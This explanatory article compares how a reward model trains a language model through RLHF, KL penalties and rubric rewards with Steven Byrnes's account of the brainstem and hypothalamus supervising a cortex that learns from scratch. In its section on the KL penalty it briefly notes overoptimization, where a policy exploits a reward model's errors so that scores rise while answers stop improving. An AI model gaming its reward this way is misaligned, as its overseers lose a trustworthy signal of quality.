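# The brain's steering subsystem and the reward model in language model training

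## How a reward model trains a language model

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, proposes that inborn circuits in the human hypothalamus and brainstem supervise the rest of the brain, sending reward and other teaching signals to a cortex that learns its model of the world from scratch. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, also have a supervisor for part of their training, often a *reward model*, which is a neural network that scores their answers. The question is whether these two supervisors play the same role in learning, and what that would imply about kindness in people and in language models.

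Training a language model with a reward model is a form of *reinforcement learning*. A system acts, the act is given a score, and an update rule makes high-scoring acts more likely. The part that chooses acts is the *policy*. The part that computes the score is the *reward function*, which can be a line of code, a person pressing a button or another neural network. Many methods add a *value function*, or critic, which is trained to predict how much reward is still to come. In chess, the final result is the reward, and a player's sense at move 20 of who is winning is a value estimate. If the two disagree, the estimate needs correcting.

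The policy is the language model itself. Its actions are the tokens (words or pieces of words) it chooses one after another or, on a coarser view, its whole answers.

The standard historical example is InstructGPT, a family of models that OpenAI made from GPT-3. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) documents the training in detail, including the learning rates. According to the RLHF Book, an online textbook, InstructGPT used the canonical version of *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), which is to collect people's preferences between answers, fit a reward model to them, and then train the language model, called the policy, against the reward model.

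### Pretraining and demonstrations

*Pretraining* comes first. The model takes a stretch of text, mostly written by people, and outputs a probability for every token that might come next. Training then raises the probability of the token that did come next, and repeats this across a large part of the internet. Nobody scores the model's outputs at this stage, because the text already contains the correct next token.

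A model fresh from pretraining has a great deal of knowledge, but it often continues a prompt instead of answering it. In an example from the RLHF Book, Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large pretrained model, receives the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It continues with George W. Bush, then the governor of Florida, a senator from Arizona and several fragments that look like calendar pages. This is a plausible continuation of a web page. Tülu 3 405B, which has been through the later stages of training, responds to the same words with two sentences that give Bush's name and the dates of his two terms. Ouyang and colleagues point out that predicting the next token on a webpage is a different objective from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely.

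They first tried to fix this with more imitation. OpenAI used a screening test to choose about 40 contractors, whom it hired to write examples of good answers. The training set had about 13,000 prompts, most of which the contractors also wrote. The researchers then trained GPT-3 on these examples, again by next-token prediction. This step, *supervised fine-tuning*, turns a model that continues any document into one that continues a prompt the way a competent assistant would.

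A demonstration shows one acceptable answer, but it doesn't show which other answers would have been nearly as good or much worse. Writing a good answer also takes longer than recognizing one. Comparing answers avoids both problems, and the reward model is trained on these comparisons.

### Fitting a reward model to preferences

For the next step, Ouyang and colleagues used about 33,000 prompts, some 27,000 of them from customers of OpenAI's programming interface. For each prompt, the contractors ranked between four and nine of the models' answers from best to worst. A ranking of four answers contains six pairwise comparisons and a ranking of nine contains 36, so there were roughly ten times as many pairs as prompts.

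OpenAI instructed the contractors in writing to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness when they labeled the reward model's training data. For the final evaluations of the policy, OpenAI changed the instructions to put truthfulness and harmlessness first, and listed treating other people with kindness and respect as an example of harmless behavior.

The reward model begins life as a language model too. Engineers remove its last layer, which turns internal activity into next-token probabilities, and put in a layer that outputs a single number. Given a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$, the network now returns a score $r(x, y)$. At first the scores mean nothing. Training gives them meaning through a formula that statisticians know as the Bradley–Terry model, which ties the gap between two scores to the chance that a person prefers one answer to the other:

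$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \text{sigmoid}(r_A - r_B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

In an example prompt from the RLHF Book, someone has to give a presentation tomorrow and is panicking. One answer bluntly tells them to practice a few times, get some sleep and stop overthinking. The other acknowledges that the situation is stressful, then suggests one quick practice run and a rest. Suppose a contractor prefers the warmer answer, and the half-trained reward model scores it 1.5 and the blunt one 0.3. The difference is 1.2, and the sigmoid of 1.2 is 0.77, so the model assigns a 77 percent probability to the contractor's choice. The training loss is the negative logarithm of that probability, 0.26.

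If the contractor had picked the blunt answer, the loss would have been 1.46, because the model gave that choice a probability of only 0.23. Each comparison raises the winner's score and lowers the loser's in proportion to one minus the probability the model gave the winner. That factor is 0.23 when the contractor prefers the warm answer and 0.77 when the contractor prefers the blunt one. After enough comparisons, the gaps between scores match how often people prefer one sort of answer to another, as closely as the network can fit them.

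The predicted probabilities depend only on the differences between scores. Adding 100 to every score would leave them unchanged, so a score of 3 has no absolute meaning. Ouyang and colleagues set the zero point by convention, shifting the scores so that the contractors' own demonstrations averaged 0.

To test how well reward models predict people's preferences, Ouyang and colleagues split their contractors into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. The models picked the preferred answer 72.4 percent of the time for contractors whose judgments they had trained on, and 69.6 percent of the time for contractors in the group left out. The contractors agreed with one another only 72.6 percent of the time, so much of the error is probably disagreement between people, which no single score could capture. The small drop for the left-out group suggests that the models had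 learned something more general than the habits of particular raters, though all the contractors had passed the same screening test. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that the procedure fits the language model to the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their contractors and the researchers themselves.

The reward model was also small. OpenAI trained policies with 1.3 billion, 6 billion and 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) and used a single reward model of 6 billion parameters for all of them. The largest policy was about 29 times the size of the reward model. A reward model of 175 billion parameters could in principle fit the comparisons better, but its training was less stable and it would have needed far more computation.

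The reward model also overfitted after a single pass when the researchers shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, because each answer appeared in several pairs. They avoided this by processing all the comparisons for a prompt together.

### Reinforcement learning against the reward model

The reward model now serves as the reward function. Ouyang and colleagues used about 31,000 customer prompts without human labels. The policy, which starts as the fine-tuned model, receives a prompt and writes an answer. The reward model takes both and returns a score. The episode then ends, so the answer has no further consequences, and the next prompt is unrelated. Training ran for 256,000 episodes, or about eight answers per prompt.

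The update rule compares each answer's score with a forecast from the value function, because the score alone doesn't show whether the answer was better or worse than usual for that prompt. Suppose the value function forecasts 0.9 for the panicking speaker's prompt. If the warm answer scores 1.5, it beats the forecast by 0.6, so the update makes its tokens more probable in that context. A blunt answer that scores 0.3 falls short by 0.6, so its tokens become less probable. The value function's forecasts are also adjusted toward the actual scores. InstructGPT's value function had 6 billion parameters and started as a copy of the reward model. Training then changed the value function, while the reward model continued to provide the scores.

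*Proximal policy optimization* (PPO) carried out the updates. Its main feature is a limit on how much a single batch of answers can change the policy. The reward is one number for an entire answer, which may run to hundreds of tokens, so the algorithm needs many samples to determine which tokens contributed to it.

There is a second brake, and it matters more for what the policy finally becomes. The reward model is an imperfect stand-in for human judgment, and its errors are there for the policy to find. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), this is why RLHF usually adds a *KL penalty*, a charge for moving away from the model that training started from (the danger it guards against is *overoptimization*, where scores go on rising after the answers have stopped improving). The full objective is

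$$\text{maximize} \quad \mathbb{E}\left[r(x, y)\right] - \beta \, \text{KL}\left(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\right)$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the frozen starting model, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) penalty. For each answer that $\pi$ writes, we divide its probability under $\pi$ by its probability under $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The KL divergence is the average of the logarithms of these ratios. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities and grows as those probabilities move apart.

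In practice, training applies the penalty at each token but adds the reward model's score only at the end of the answer. InstructGPT used a $\beta$ of 0.02. If the old model gave a token a probability of 0.25 and the new one gives it 0.5, the penalty for that token is 0.02 times the natural logarithm of 2, or about 0.014. This is small compared with a score of 1.5, but the penalties add up over a long answer.

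Ouyang and colleagues found that even with the penalty for drifting from the starting model, their policies' scores fell on some public language benchmarks. They greatly reduced these declines by mixing ordinary next-token training on pretraining text into the reinforcement learning, with eight pretraining examples for every episode. The final InstructGPT models were therefore trained to score well on the reward model, stay close to the starting model and keep predicting pretraining text.

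Contractors preferred the answers of the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of plain GPT-3 about 85 percent of the time. They also preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter version to plain GPT-3, a model more than 100 times its size. On tasks where the answer should contain only information from the supplied text, InstructGPT invented information 21 percent of the time, compared with 41 percent for GPT-3. Supervised fine-tuning on demonstrations contributed to all three results, so they reflect the whole training process, not the reward model alone.

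### The ideal solution

The objective has an exact solution, and it is simple enough to work by hand. Fix a prompt and treat the probability of each possible answer as a quantity one can choose freely, provided that the probabilities add up to one. Set the derivative of the objective to zero for each answer. What comes out is that the logarithm of new probability over old probability must equal $r/\beta$ plus a constant that is the same for every answer. Undo the logarithm:

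$$\pi(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)} \, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) \, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The new probability is proportional to the old probability times $\exp(r/\beta)$, and $Z$ is the number that makes the new probabilities sum to one. An appendix to *EXACT* (2026) gives the full derivation and explains that there is only one solution because the objective is strictly concave and so has a single peak. The appendix credits the result to Rafailov and colleagues (2023), whose work made it possible to train on preferences without a separate reward model.

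Suppose a prompt has only three possible answers, and set $\beta$ to 1.

| Answer | Old probability | Reward | exp(reward) | Product | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.32 |
| B | 0.39 | 1 | 2.72 | 1.06 | 0.57 |
| C | 0.01 | 3 | 20.09 | 0.20 | 0.11 |

The products add up to 1.86, and dividing each product by that total gives the last column. Answer C has by far the highest reward, and its probability rises elevenfold, but it is still the least likely of the three because its initial probability was close to zero.

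The KL penalty is why the best policy under this objective writes the best answer, C, only one time in nine. Training raises the average reward from 0.42 to 0.89, and subtracting the penalty of 0.27 leaves 0.62. A policy that always wrote C would get a reward of 3 every time, but its penalty would be the logarithm of 100, or 4.61, for a net result of about −1.6. This is lower than the 0.42 the model scores without training, when the penalty is zero.

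$\beta$ sets how much the old model counts. With $\beta$ at 10, the probabilities would barely change, to about 0.57, 0.41 and 0.01. With $\beta$ at 0.5, they would be 0.08, 0.38 and 0.54, making C the most likely answer. As $\beta$ shrinks toward zero, the policy concentrates on the highest-scoring answers among those to which the starting model gives a nonzero probability, according to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning. A fourth answer with an old probability of exactly zero and a reward of 10 would still have a probability of zero, because with $\beta$ at 1 the reward only multiplies the old probability by 22,026.

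A real language model almost never gives an answer a probability of exactly zero, but many answers are so unlikely that they are almost certain not to appear during training. If the starting model would write some answer once in a trillion attempts, 256,000 episodes will almost certainly never produce it, so the reward model will never score it and no update will favor it. Training can sometimes reach such an answer in stages, when rewards for nearby answers make the next step more likely. Within a single stage, though, the reward acts on what the policy already writes.

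*Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) connects the formula with Bayes' rule for updating beliefs. The starting model corresponds to the prior, and $\exp(r/\beta)$ corresponds to the likelihood of the evidence. On this reading, the reward model reweights a distribution already learned from pretraining and demonstrations.

Actual training runs fall short of the optimum the formula describes. PPO and its relatives work on substitute objectives that approximate the true one. InstructGPT set $\beta$ to 0.02, so at the optimum a reward difference of 0.1 between two answers should multiply the odds between them by $e^5$, about 148, and a difference of 1 should multiply the odds by $e^{50}$, about $5 \times 10^{21}$. A policy at that optimum would write almost nothing except its top-scoring answers, and InstructGPT's 256,000 training episodes are very unlikely to bring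 a model that far. The formula is therefore a better guide to the direction of training than to where a given run stops, which also depends on when the engineers end it.

Researchers disagree about how much a reward can add to what pretraining supplies. The RLHF Book favors what it calls the elicitation view, in which the pretrained model determines most of the final model's potential and later training draws it out. But it rejects the stronger claim that later training only changes style. After reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, pretrained models write out long chains of reasoning and score higher on a range of reasoning tests, which is hard to explain as a change in style alone.

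### Where the score comes from in 2025 and 2026

The reward $r$ in the objective need not come from a network that has learned from human preferences. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* shows that training on preferences and training on checkable answers share the same mathematical form and differ only in the source of the reward. InstructGPT's reward came from a preference model. Laboratories now use several sources of reward, often to train a single system.

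Anthropic still uses preferences to train its models. The system card released with Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 lists both RLHF and reinforcement learning from AI feedback among the training methods. With AI feedback, a language model makes some of the judgments that contractors would otherwise make. In July 2026, Anthropic wrote that the later training of Claude Opus 5 aims to produce an assistant whose behavior fits the values in Claude's *constitution*, a written statement of the character the company wants the model to have. It also reported that paid crowd workers carry out preference selection for this model. Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists preference data for reinforcement learning among the types of text in the training corpus.

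In mathematics and programming, a mechanical check can replace the learned reward model and is more reliable. It gives a *verifiable reward* when the final number matches the known solution or the program passes its tests. *K2-Think* (2025) describes a reasoning system trained this way on nearly 92,000 prompts with checkable answers, in mathematics, code, science, logic, simulation and questions about tables. The paper presents the method as simpler and less costly than training on preferences, since it trains directly for correctness.

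According to the RLHF Book, the name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" comes from work on the Tülu 3 models in autumn 2024, and DeepSeek's R1 model then made the approach famous. Reinforcement learning for R1 took 147,000 hours of processor time and pretraining its base model took 2.8 million, so reinforcement learning made up about 5 percent of the total. Laboratories have since devoted a larger share of their computation to reinforcement learning.

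Many of these newer systems also don't use a value function. K2-Think and DeepSeek's models use *group relative policy optimization* (GRPO), in which the policy generates several answers to the same prompt and the update compares each answer's reward with the group's average. This average replaces the forecast that InstructGPT got from its value function.

No unit test can check whether an answer comforted a panicking speaker. For tasks of that sort, developers increasingly turn to *rubrics*: lists of written criteria, each with a weight, that a language model applies to an answer. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) gives the usual form of the reward as a weighted sum,

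$$r(x, y) = \sum_k w_k \, s(c_k, x, y)$$

where $s$ is the grader's score for the answer on criterion $c_k$ and $w_k$ is that criterion's weight. In *DR Tulu* (2025), a project that trained a model to write long research answers with the help of a search engine, each question had its own rubric, and the grading model gave 0, 0.5 or 1 on each item.

Suppose the rubric for the panicking speaker had three items: the answer acknowledges the distress (weight 2), it offers something to do tonight (weight 3), and it is short (weight 1). The warm answer might score 1, 1 and 0.5, for a reward of 5.5, and the blunt one 0, 1 and 1, for a reward of 4. Without the first item, the blunt answer would score higher, 4 against 3.5. The rubric's writer states the value of warmth as a number that anyone can read and dispute, whereas a preference model learns it implicitly from thousands of contractors' choices.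 The grader still uses learned judgment to decide how well an answer "acknowledges the distress", so applying the rubric isn't mechanical.

In *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek describes a model for which it kept simple rules and test cases to score tasks that are easy to check. For other tasks, it replaced the conventional reward model, which outputs a single number, with rubrics and a *generative* reward model, which reasons about an answer in text before judging it. The policy itself acts as the generative reward model, and reinforcement learning improves its judging and its answering together. DeepSeek claims that this method produces very robust scores from only a small set of human annotations, but the claim still needs independent confirmation.

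These rewards reach the released model indirectly. DeepSeek first trained specialist models by reinforcement learning, each in its own domain, and then trained a single model to reproduce their outputs. This second step replaced the mixed round of reinforcement learning in DeepSeek's previous recipe. InstructGPT's reward model was a separate network of 6 billion parameters that stayed fixed while the policy changed, whereas on DeepSeek-V4's harder tasks the same network is both grader and policy, so each update changes both.

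## The steering subsystem and how it trains the cortex

OpenAI finished InstructGPT's reward model before reinforcement learning began. In Byrnes's account, the genome likewise builds most of the brain's reward machinery before a person learns anything. He gives this account in a series of online posts, revised in 2026, on the safety of "brain-like AGI", a hypothetical artificial general intelligence that would work on the same principles as the human brain. He presents most of the neuroscience as his own current belief rather than a consensus in the field.

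### Learning from scratch

The model divides the brain into parts that *learn from scratch* and parts that don't. A part learns from scratch if its outputs at first help the animal no more often than chance, and become useful only through learning within the animal's lifetime. In *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 2. “Learning from scratch” in the brain*, Byrnes compares such a part to a neural network with random starting weights, or to a blank flash drive, which isn't useful until something is saved on it.

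He estimates that more than 90 percent of the human brain by volume learns from scratch. This *learning subsystem* includes the cortex (the folded outer layer), the hippocampus, the amygdala, the cerebellum and the striatum (a group of structures deep in the brain with close links to the cortex). The rest is the *steering subsystem*, mainly the hypothalamus and the brainstem, which produce useful behavior from birth.

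The genome specifies the cortex's learning rules, its large-scale wiring and how fast each region learns, so a cortex that learns from scratch isn't a blank slate. It can also learn from other parts of the brain, not only from the outside world. Byrnes imagines a bird whose brainstem can recognize a good song but has no instructions for singing one. The bird could learn to sing by trial and error, using its inborn ability to recognize a good song as the standard, and we would still call the song innate.

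In *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 3. Two subsystems*, Byrnes compares the steering subsystem's contents to what programmers call business logic, such as the lines in a tax program that attach a certain form if the company is in California. When an animal is undernourished, for example, inborn circuits produce hunger, start rewarding the cortex for finding food, slow the animal's growth and reduce its fertility. The inborn components of the reward function are *innate drives*. On this account, squirrels and people have roughly similar learning algorithms in the cortex, and squirrels learn to bury nuts while people learn to seek status largely because their brainstems reward different things.

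The division resembles the *triune brain*, a theory that Paul MacLean and Carl Sagan popularized in the 1960s and 1970s. According to the theory, a "lizard brain", a limbic system and a neocortex evolved in that order, each on top of the last. Byrnes calls this rubbish, partly because the earliest vertebrates already had precursors of all three layers half a billion years ago. His own model doesn't depend on that order, since he thinks both subsystems are at least that old and have become more elaborate. This answers the evolutionary objection, but it doesn't show that he has drawn the boundary in the right place, which depends on what each part can do without learning.

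Another objection is that the hypothalamus also changes with experience. A mouse that keeps winning fights becomes more aggressive because a connection there strengthens, and a rat that repeatedly runs dangerously short of salt develops a stronger baseline appetite for it. Byrnes regards these as single adjustable quantities, like the health score in a video game. Engineers can usually improve a trained network by making it larger, but it's unclear what it would mean to add capacity to a single quantity.

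The superior colliculus, a visual center in the brainstem, is a less clear case. It keeps maps of sight, sound and eye movement aligned, and can correct them in an animal wearing prism glasses. Byrnes guesses that about eight adjustable numbers might be enough for this, but says he doesn't know the details. He also accepts that there may be no sharp line between the two kinds of change. The rest of his model depends on a limit on capacity, meaning that experience can adjust settings in the hypothalamus but can't store a concept of debt or friendship there.

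### Why the brain processes its senses twice

A dark shape that expands in the upper part of a mouse's field of view is often a bird coming down. Mice run from such shapes, apparently because a detector in the brainstem connects directly to a circuit for running away. The mouse's visual cortex is much better at recognizing things, so it may seem odd that the escape response didn't evolve to rely on it.

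Byrnes argues that the visual cortex learns its patterns from what the animal sees. A group of neurons there may come to respond to expanding dark shapes, but whether this happens, and in which neurons, depends on the animal's experience. Because nothing identifies those neurons in advance, the genome can't contain instructions for connecting them to the circuit for running away, so an inborn reaction to a sight needs a detector that is also inborn.

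Other senses have the same arrangement. Taste signals go to the gustatory cortex and to a cluster of neurons in the medulla, the lowest part of the brainstem. In fruit flies, smell signals go to the mushroom body, which learns, and to the lateral horn, which can respond without learning. The neuroscientist David Linden has cited the duplication as an example of clumsy evolutionary design, but Byrnes thinks a good engineer would include both systems, because a learned one can recognize the smell of one particular tree, which no inborn detector could have evolved to do.

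This is a serious problem for the model, because the steering subsystem has detectors for sweetness, pain and looming shapes but none for a bad grade or an unpaid loan. People still feel sick about unpaid loans, so some part of the brain must connect the concepts a person learns to circuits present at birth.

### Thought Assessors

Byrnes's translator is a simple kind of learned predictor. He introduces it in *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 4. The short-term predictor* with the example of a person who often hears someone yell "Fore!" on a golf course and then gets hit in the face. After enough repetitions, the person flinches at the shout.

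This kind of predictor has an output (here, the command to flinch), a supervisor (the blow) and many context signals, most of them irrelevant. If certain context neurons tend to fire 0.3 seconds before the blow, their connections to the output strengthen, and next time the flinch comes early enough to help. This is supervised learning, which is faster than learning from reward because the blow shows what the output should have been, while a reward only shows whether things went well or badly.

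A *Thought Assessor* is a predictor that receives the cortex's current thought as part of its context and is trained by one particular signal from the steering subsystem. Byrnes suggests there are hundreds or thousands of them, mostly in the striatum and related structures. One might predict crying, another goosebumps and another a sweet taste. The thought of kittens shivering in cold rain can bring on tears because the assessor for crying has come to respond to the neurons that represent that thought. One especially important assessor predicts *valence*, which is how good or bad a thought is overall.

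Suppose the cortex produces the thought "I'll go to the gym". Each assessor converts the thought into a number, and the numbers together form what Byrnes calls a scorecard. Inborn circuits can use the scorecard directly because the genome determines which line carries the forecast of sweetness and which the forecast of pain. They can't use the thought itself this way, because every cortex stores its concepts differently and thoughts therefore have no standard format. The circuits combine the scorecard with their own information about hunger, injury and temperature.

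The steering subsystem then sends back the actual value of each signal. The assessors compare these values with their forecasts and adjust. The actual valence also affects the cortex. A thought with high valence persists and can start to move muscles, while a thought with negative valence fades and another replaces it. The next thought might be "What if I went to the café instead?", which might get a higher valence and persist. Byrnes cites recordings from the hippocampus of rats, which appear to imagine one route and then the other at a fork in a maze. Over a lifetime, the cortex also learns to produce thoughts with higher valence.

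The steering subsystem sets each signal's actual value either by passing the assessor's forecast through unchanged, which Byrnes calls *defer-to-predictor mode*, or by replacing it with a value from its own circuits, which he calls *override mode*. He expects that real brains often blend the two.

He gives the example of being cold and going upstairs for a sweater. During the 30 seconds on the stairs, nothing pleasant has happened yet, so the positive forecast sets the valence and keeps him walking. Once the sweater is on, inborn circuits that respond to warmth and touch set the valence instead.

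The absence of any event can also trigger an override. Byrnes retells a story from the psychiatrist David Burns, who as a schoolboy stood terrified at the top of a 12-foot ladder until, after perhaps 15 minutes, his fear disappeared for good. In Byrnes's reading, a brainstem circuit shut off an alarm that had run for a long time without any event to justify it, and the assessors that had been forecasting fear then received a large correction. The story fits the model well, but a single remembered episode would also fit other explanations of exposure therapy.

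### The temporal-difference update

The valence assessor works much like an established algorithm in machine learning. As The Transmitter's *What is intelligence?* recounts, Richard Sutton devised it in the 1980s, while he was a doctoral student, by turning mathematical models of Pavlovian conditioning into a learning rule. The problem was that rewards often arrive at the end of a long chain of events, and linking an action directly to a reward teaches only the last step. In *temporal-difference learning*, each forecast learns from the next one:

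$$V(s_t) \leftarrow V(s_t) + \alpha\left[r_{t+1} + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)\right]$$

$V(s_t)$ is the forecast of future reward from the situation at time $t$, and $r_{t+1}$ is the reward that arrives at the next step. The discount $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes distant rewards count less, and $\alpha$ scales each correction. The expression in brackets is the prediction error.

Byrnes's toy model can take the same form. Let $\hat{v}_t$ be the assessor's guess and $v_{t+1}$ the actual valence a fraction of a second later. Then

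$$\hat{v}_t \leftarrow \hat{v}_t + \alpha\left[v_{t+1} - \hat{v}_t\right]$$

In defer-to-predictor mode, $v_{t+1}$ is the assessor's next guess, so the error is the difference between two successive guesses. This is the temporal-difference error with no reward and no discount. In override mode, inborn circuits supply $v_{t+1}$, and the update is ordinary supervised learning. An override replaces the next guess, whereas the textbook temporal-difference rule adds the reward to it.

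Suppose the guess just before the sweater goes on is 0, the override is 8 and $\alpha$ is 0.5. The guess then rises to 4. If the assessor stored a separate value for every 0.3-second step, a 30-second walk would contain 100 steps, and the improvement would reach one step further back on each trip. The guess at the foot of the stairs would not improve until about the hundredth trip.

People learn faster than that. Byrnes points out that the concept "I'm getting my sweater" stays active during the whole walk and when the sweater goes on. The assessor attaches the new valence to that concept, so the guess at the foot of the stairs can rise after one trip.

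He also thinks the brain must sometimes suspend the rule. For example, a phone alarm might go off just after someone doing math homework considers taking the square root of both sides. The alarm's valence isn't evidence about whether taking the square root is a good idea, so he proposes that the learning rate briefly drops to zero.

Valence doesn't exactly match either the textbook reward or the textbook value function. While someone climbs the stairs to get a sweater, valence is a forecast, like a value function, and when they put the sweater on, it is closer to a reward. Even then, it depends on what the person is thinking, whereas textbook rewards usually depend only on the situation and the action. The same round of golf, for example, can be pleasant or unpleasant depending on how the player thinks about it.

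### Coming to want a cake

Byrnes's longest example starts with a slice of prinsesstårta, a Swedish cake, that he ate two years earlier. He already had plenty of concepts about cake, because his cortex had spent years learning to predict its sensory input. This learning doesn't depend on reward, since the actual input shows whether a prediction was right. If someone had asked, he would have said the cake would be good, but his Thought Assessors were predicting only a mild reaction.

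When he took the first bite, taste signals went to both the gustatory cortex and the medulla. The gustatory cortex used them to update his picture of the world. In the medulla, inborn circuits combined them with information about the state of his body and produced salivation, hormone release and a strongly positive valence. The assessors' forecasts had been too low, so the assessors adjusted their connections to whatever was active in the cortex at that moment, including the concept "myself eating prinsesstårta". This connected an inborn reaction to certain tastes with a concept that no genome could have specified.

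Any thought that activates the cake concept now gets some positive valence. An idle memory of the cake gets a little, an idea for how to buy one gets more, and a firm decision to call the bakery gets even more. The cortex tends to keep a thought that has a higher valence than the one before it, so Byrnes goes from remembering the cake to planning how to buy one to picking up the phone. Getting the cake is now an explicit goal, though the innate drive behind it concerns only taste and nutrition.

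A reader asked why a vivid fantasy of eating cake wouldn't win out over a dull plan to find a cash machine. Byrnes replied that some signals in the cortex must distinguish workable plans from daydreams, since people can tell them apart. The assessors would learn early in life that workable plans are more often soon followed by the real thing. He says he has no rigorous model of this step. It is the weakest part of the example, because it has to explain how liking something leads to competent action.

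*Social agency*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, raises a different objection to the example, arguing that the apparent plan is a socially learned association with thinking about food and involves no planning with a learned world model. That could well be true of ordering a cake, which many people have seen others do. But the objection is about how people get from a desire to an action, and doesn't address why the cake appealed to Byrnes.

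The other assessors can change the outcome. If Byrnes is nauseous when he calls the bakery, the forecast "this will lead to eating" reaches circuits that also register the nausea, and the valence drops. The same mechanism would let a salt-deprived rat pursue a salt cue it had learned to avoid. Byrnes might still order the cake by thinking of himself as a person with foresight, because that thought gets a different scorecard.

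### Where the wish to be good comes from

Byrnes claims that all motivations come ultimately from the steering subsystem. It is easy to accept that hunger starts in the hypothalamus, but the claim also covers the wish to be honest, to understand the universe or to free one's country. Any comparison with a reward model depends on this claim.

Byrnes illustrates the claim with a person on hunger strike. The striker may feel that the desire to eat is a bodily urge and the desire for freedom comes from reason or from a better self. Byrnes argues that both come from innate drives, and that feeling one desire is more truly "me" doesn't reveal which part of the brain that desire started in. He criticizes the inventor and neuroscience writer Jeff Hawkins for confusing the feeling with the origin. Hawkins writes that the neocortex's model of the world has no goals or values, but he also writes that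 "we", meaning that same model, aspire to a better future against the resistance of the old brain, which would require the model to have goals.

Byrnes's main argument is that the chain of reasons for being fair or loyal must end in something that simply feels good or bad, and that social instincts supply this feeling. If someone tells you to put pebbles in your ears because your ears ought to have pebbles in them, no further explanation will move you unless it reaches something you already care about. He makes a similar point about MuZero, a DeepMind game-playing system that learns by reinforcement. If its reward were always zero, it would make random moves forever and never start fighting for justice.

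He also cites high-functioning sociopaths, who can correctly answer questions about what is honorable but don't care about it. This evidence is informal, since it relies partly on a couple of people he has known, but it illustrates that a person can know what is right without wanting to do it.

The regress shows that a learner needs some source of value that it didn't reason its way to, but not that evolution provided a separate drive for kindness or fairness. A child might learn to be fair because unfairness brings punishment and lost friends, and the habit might outlast its original rewards. This explanation also traces fairness back to the steering subsystem, so it is compatible with Byrnes's claim as stated. He would not, though, count fairness that remains a means to an end, such as winning allies, as real ethical motivation.

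A reader asked Byrnes whether, in defer-to-predictor mode, all the information that guides a person's thoughts comes from the learned part of the brain. He replied that within the limits of his model this is basically right. An adult can therefore spend an afternoon acting on principle while learned forecasts do all the evaluating. The word "ultimately" in the claim refers to where those forecasts came from, which is a lifetime of corrections from inborn circuits.

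### Responding to "colleague" and "shame"

Cake is an easy case because sugar on the tongue triggers an inborn detector. In Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*, the neuroscience researcher Adam Marblestone imagines a harder case, in which he makes a mistake in front of another scientist whose work he admires and feels ashamed. The shame comes largely from a negative signal in the steering subsystem, which has no representation of a scientist, a professional acquaintance or admiration.

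Marblestone connects this with what the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad called the symbol grounding problem, the question of how abstract symbols become connected to the things they stand for. In Byrnes's model, the inborn circuits never acquire the concept. A Thought Assessor starts with inputs from many neurons in the learning subsystem and learns to predict one inborn signal. Connections from neurons that improve the prediction survive, and the others weaken. After enough experience, the neurons for "a person I admire has noticed my mistake" can set off the signal, though the circuit that produces it still receives only a number.

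Laughter is the best-developed example. Byrnes proposes that circuits in the hypothalamus trigger laughter when there are mild signs of danger and good evidence of safety, as when someone tickles a baby or plays peekaboo. Researchers have found circuits for laughter-like responses to tickling in rats. As a child grows up, the assessors learn to predict danger and safety from more abstract patterns, such as an awkward silence or a surprising turn in a story. The same circuit, which evolved for play fighting, can then make an adult laugh at a joke about a job interview.

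The general strategy has worked in at least one computational model. Ullman, Harari and Dorfman proposed in 2012 that infants have a simple inborn detector for one object setting another in motion. The mover is often a hand, so the detector provides labels that a learner can use to acquire the concept of a hand. An inborn face detector draws attention to the eyes, and because people tend to look toward what their hands are doing, the learner can then work out where someone is looking. Crude built-in signals led to a fairly sophisticated concept, though it concerns vision rather than motives.

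Shame still needs a starting point like the tickle or the moving hand, because an assessor can only extend an inborn reaction to new situations. Some inborn circuit must produce the right reaction in at least a few early situations. Byrnes proposes two innate drives as candidates for the social case, Sympathy Reward and Approval Reward, though nobody has found the circuits that would implement them. Sympathy Reward responds to the thought that another person feels good, and Approval Reward responds to the thought that the person who feels good is thinking about oneself.

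### Evidence about the cortex

Byrnes's model could be wrong if the cortex has more built in at birth than he assumes. Steven Pinker and most other evolutionary psychologists think the cortex contains inborn modules for particular tasks. Joshua Tenenbaum and others who model cognition with probabilistic programs also reject learning from scratch, and some researchers describe evolution as a kind of pretraining that gives the cortex useful content at birth.

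Byrnes cites a 2023 paper in which Blumberg and Adolph claim that the cortex does not control the eyes, face, head or limbs at birth, and that this control emerges slowly over the first year and beyond. In older studies, infant rats appeared to suckle normally after surgeons removed the cortex. That is good evidence that the brainstem can manage suckling, but it doesn't show what an intact cortex contributes to other behavior.

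One reader gave the example of the Virginia opossum, which is born after 11 to 13 days of gestation, climbs into its mother's pouch and attaches to one of 13 teats. The reader thought this behavior was too complicated for a brainstem and too early to be learned. Byrnes replied that a newborn could move up an odor gradient and turn in a random direction whenever it hit an obstacle, which takes very little machinery. The behavior of older babies is harder to interpret, since a three-month-old has already had about four million waking seconds to learn.

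Other evidence comes from anatomy. The adult cerebellum contains about 50 billion *granule cells*, tiny neurons thought to mix incoming signals in many different combinations. The human genome holds less than a gigabyte of information, which seems too little to specify every connection. Byrnes infers that the fine wiring is random, and genetically identical fruit flies do differ in the comparable wiring of their mushroom bodies. If the inputs are a random mixture, whatever reads them has to learn what they mean. He argues that the same applies to many areas of the cortex, which also have granule cells.

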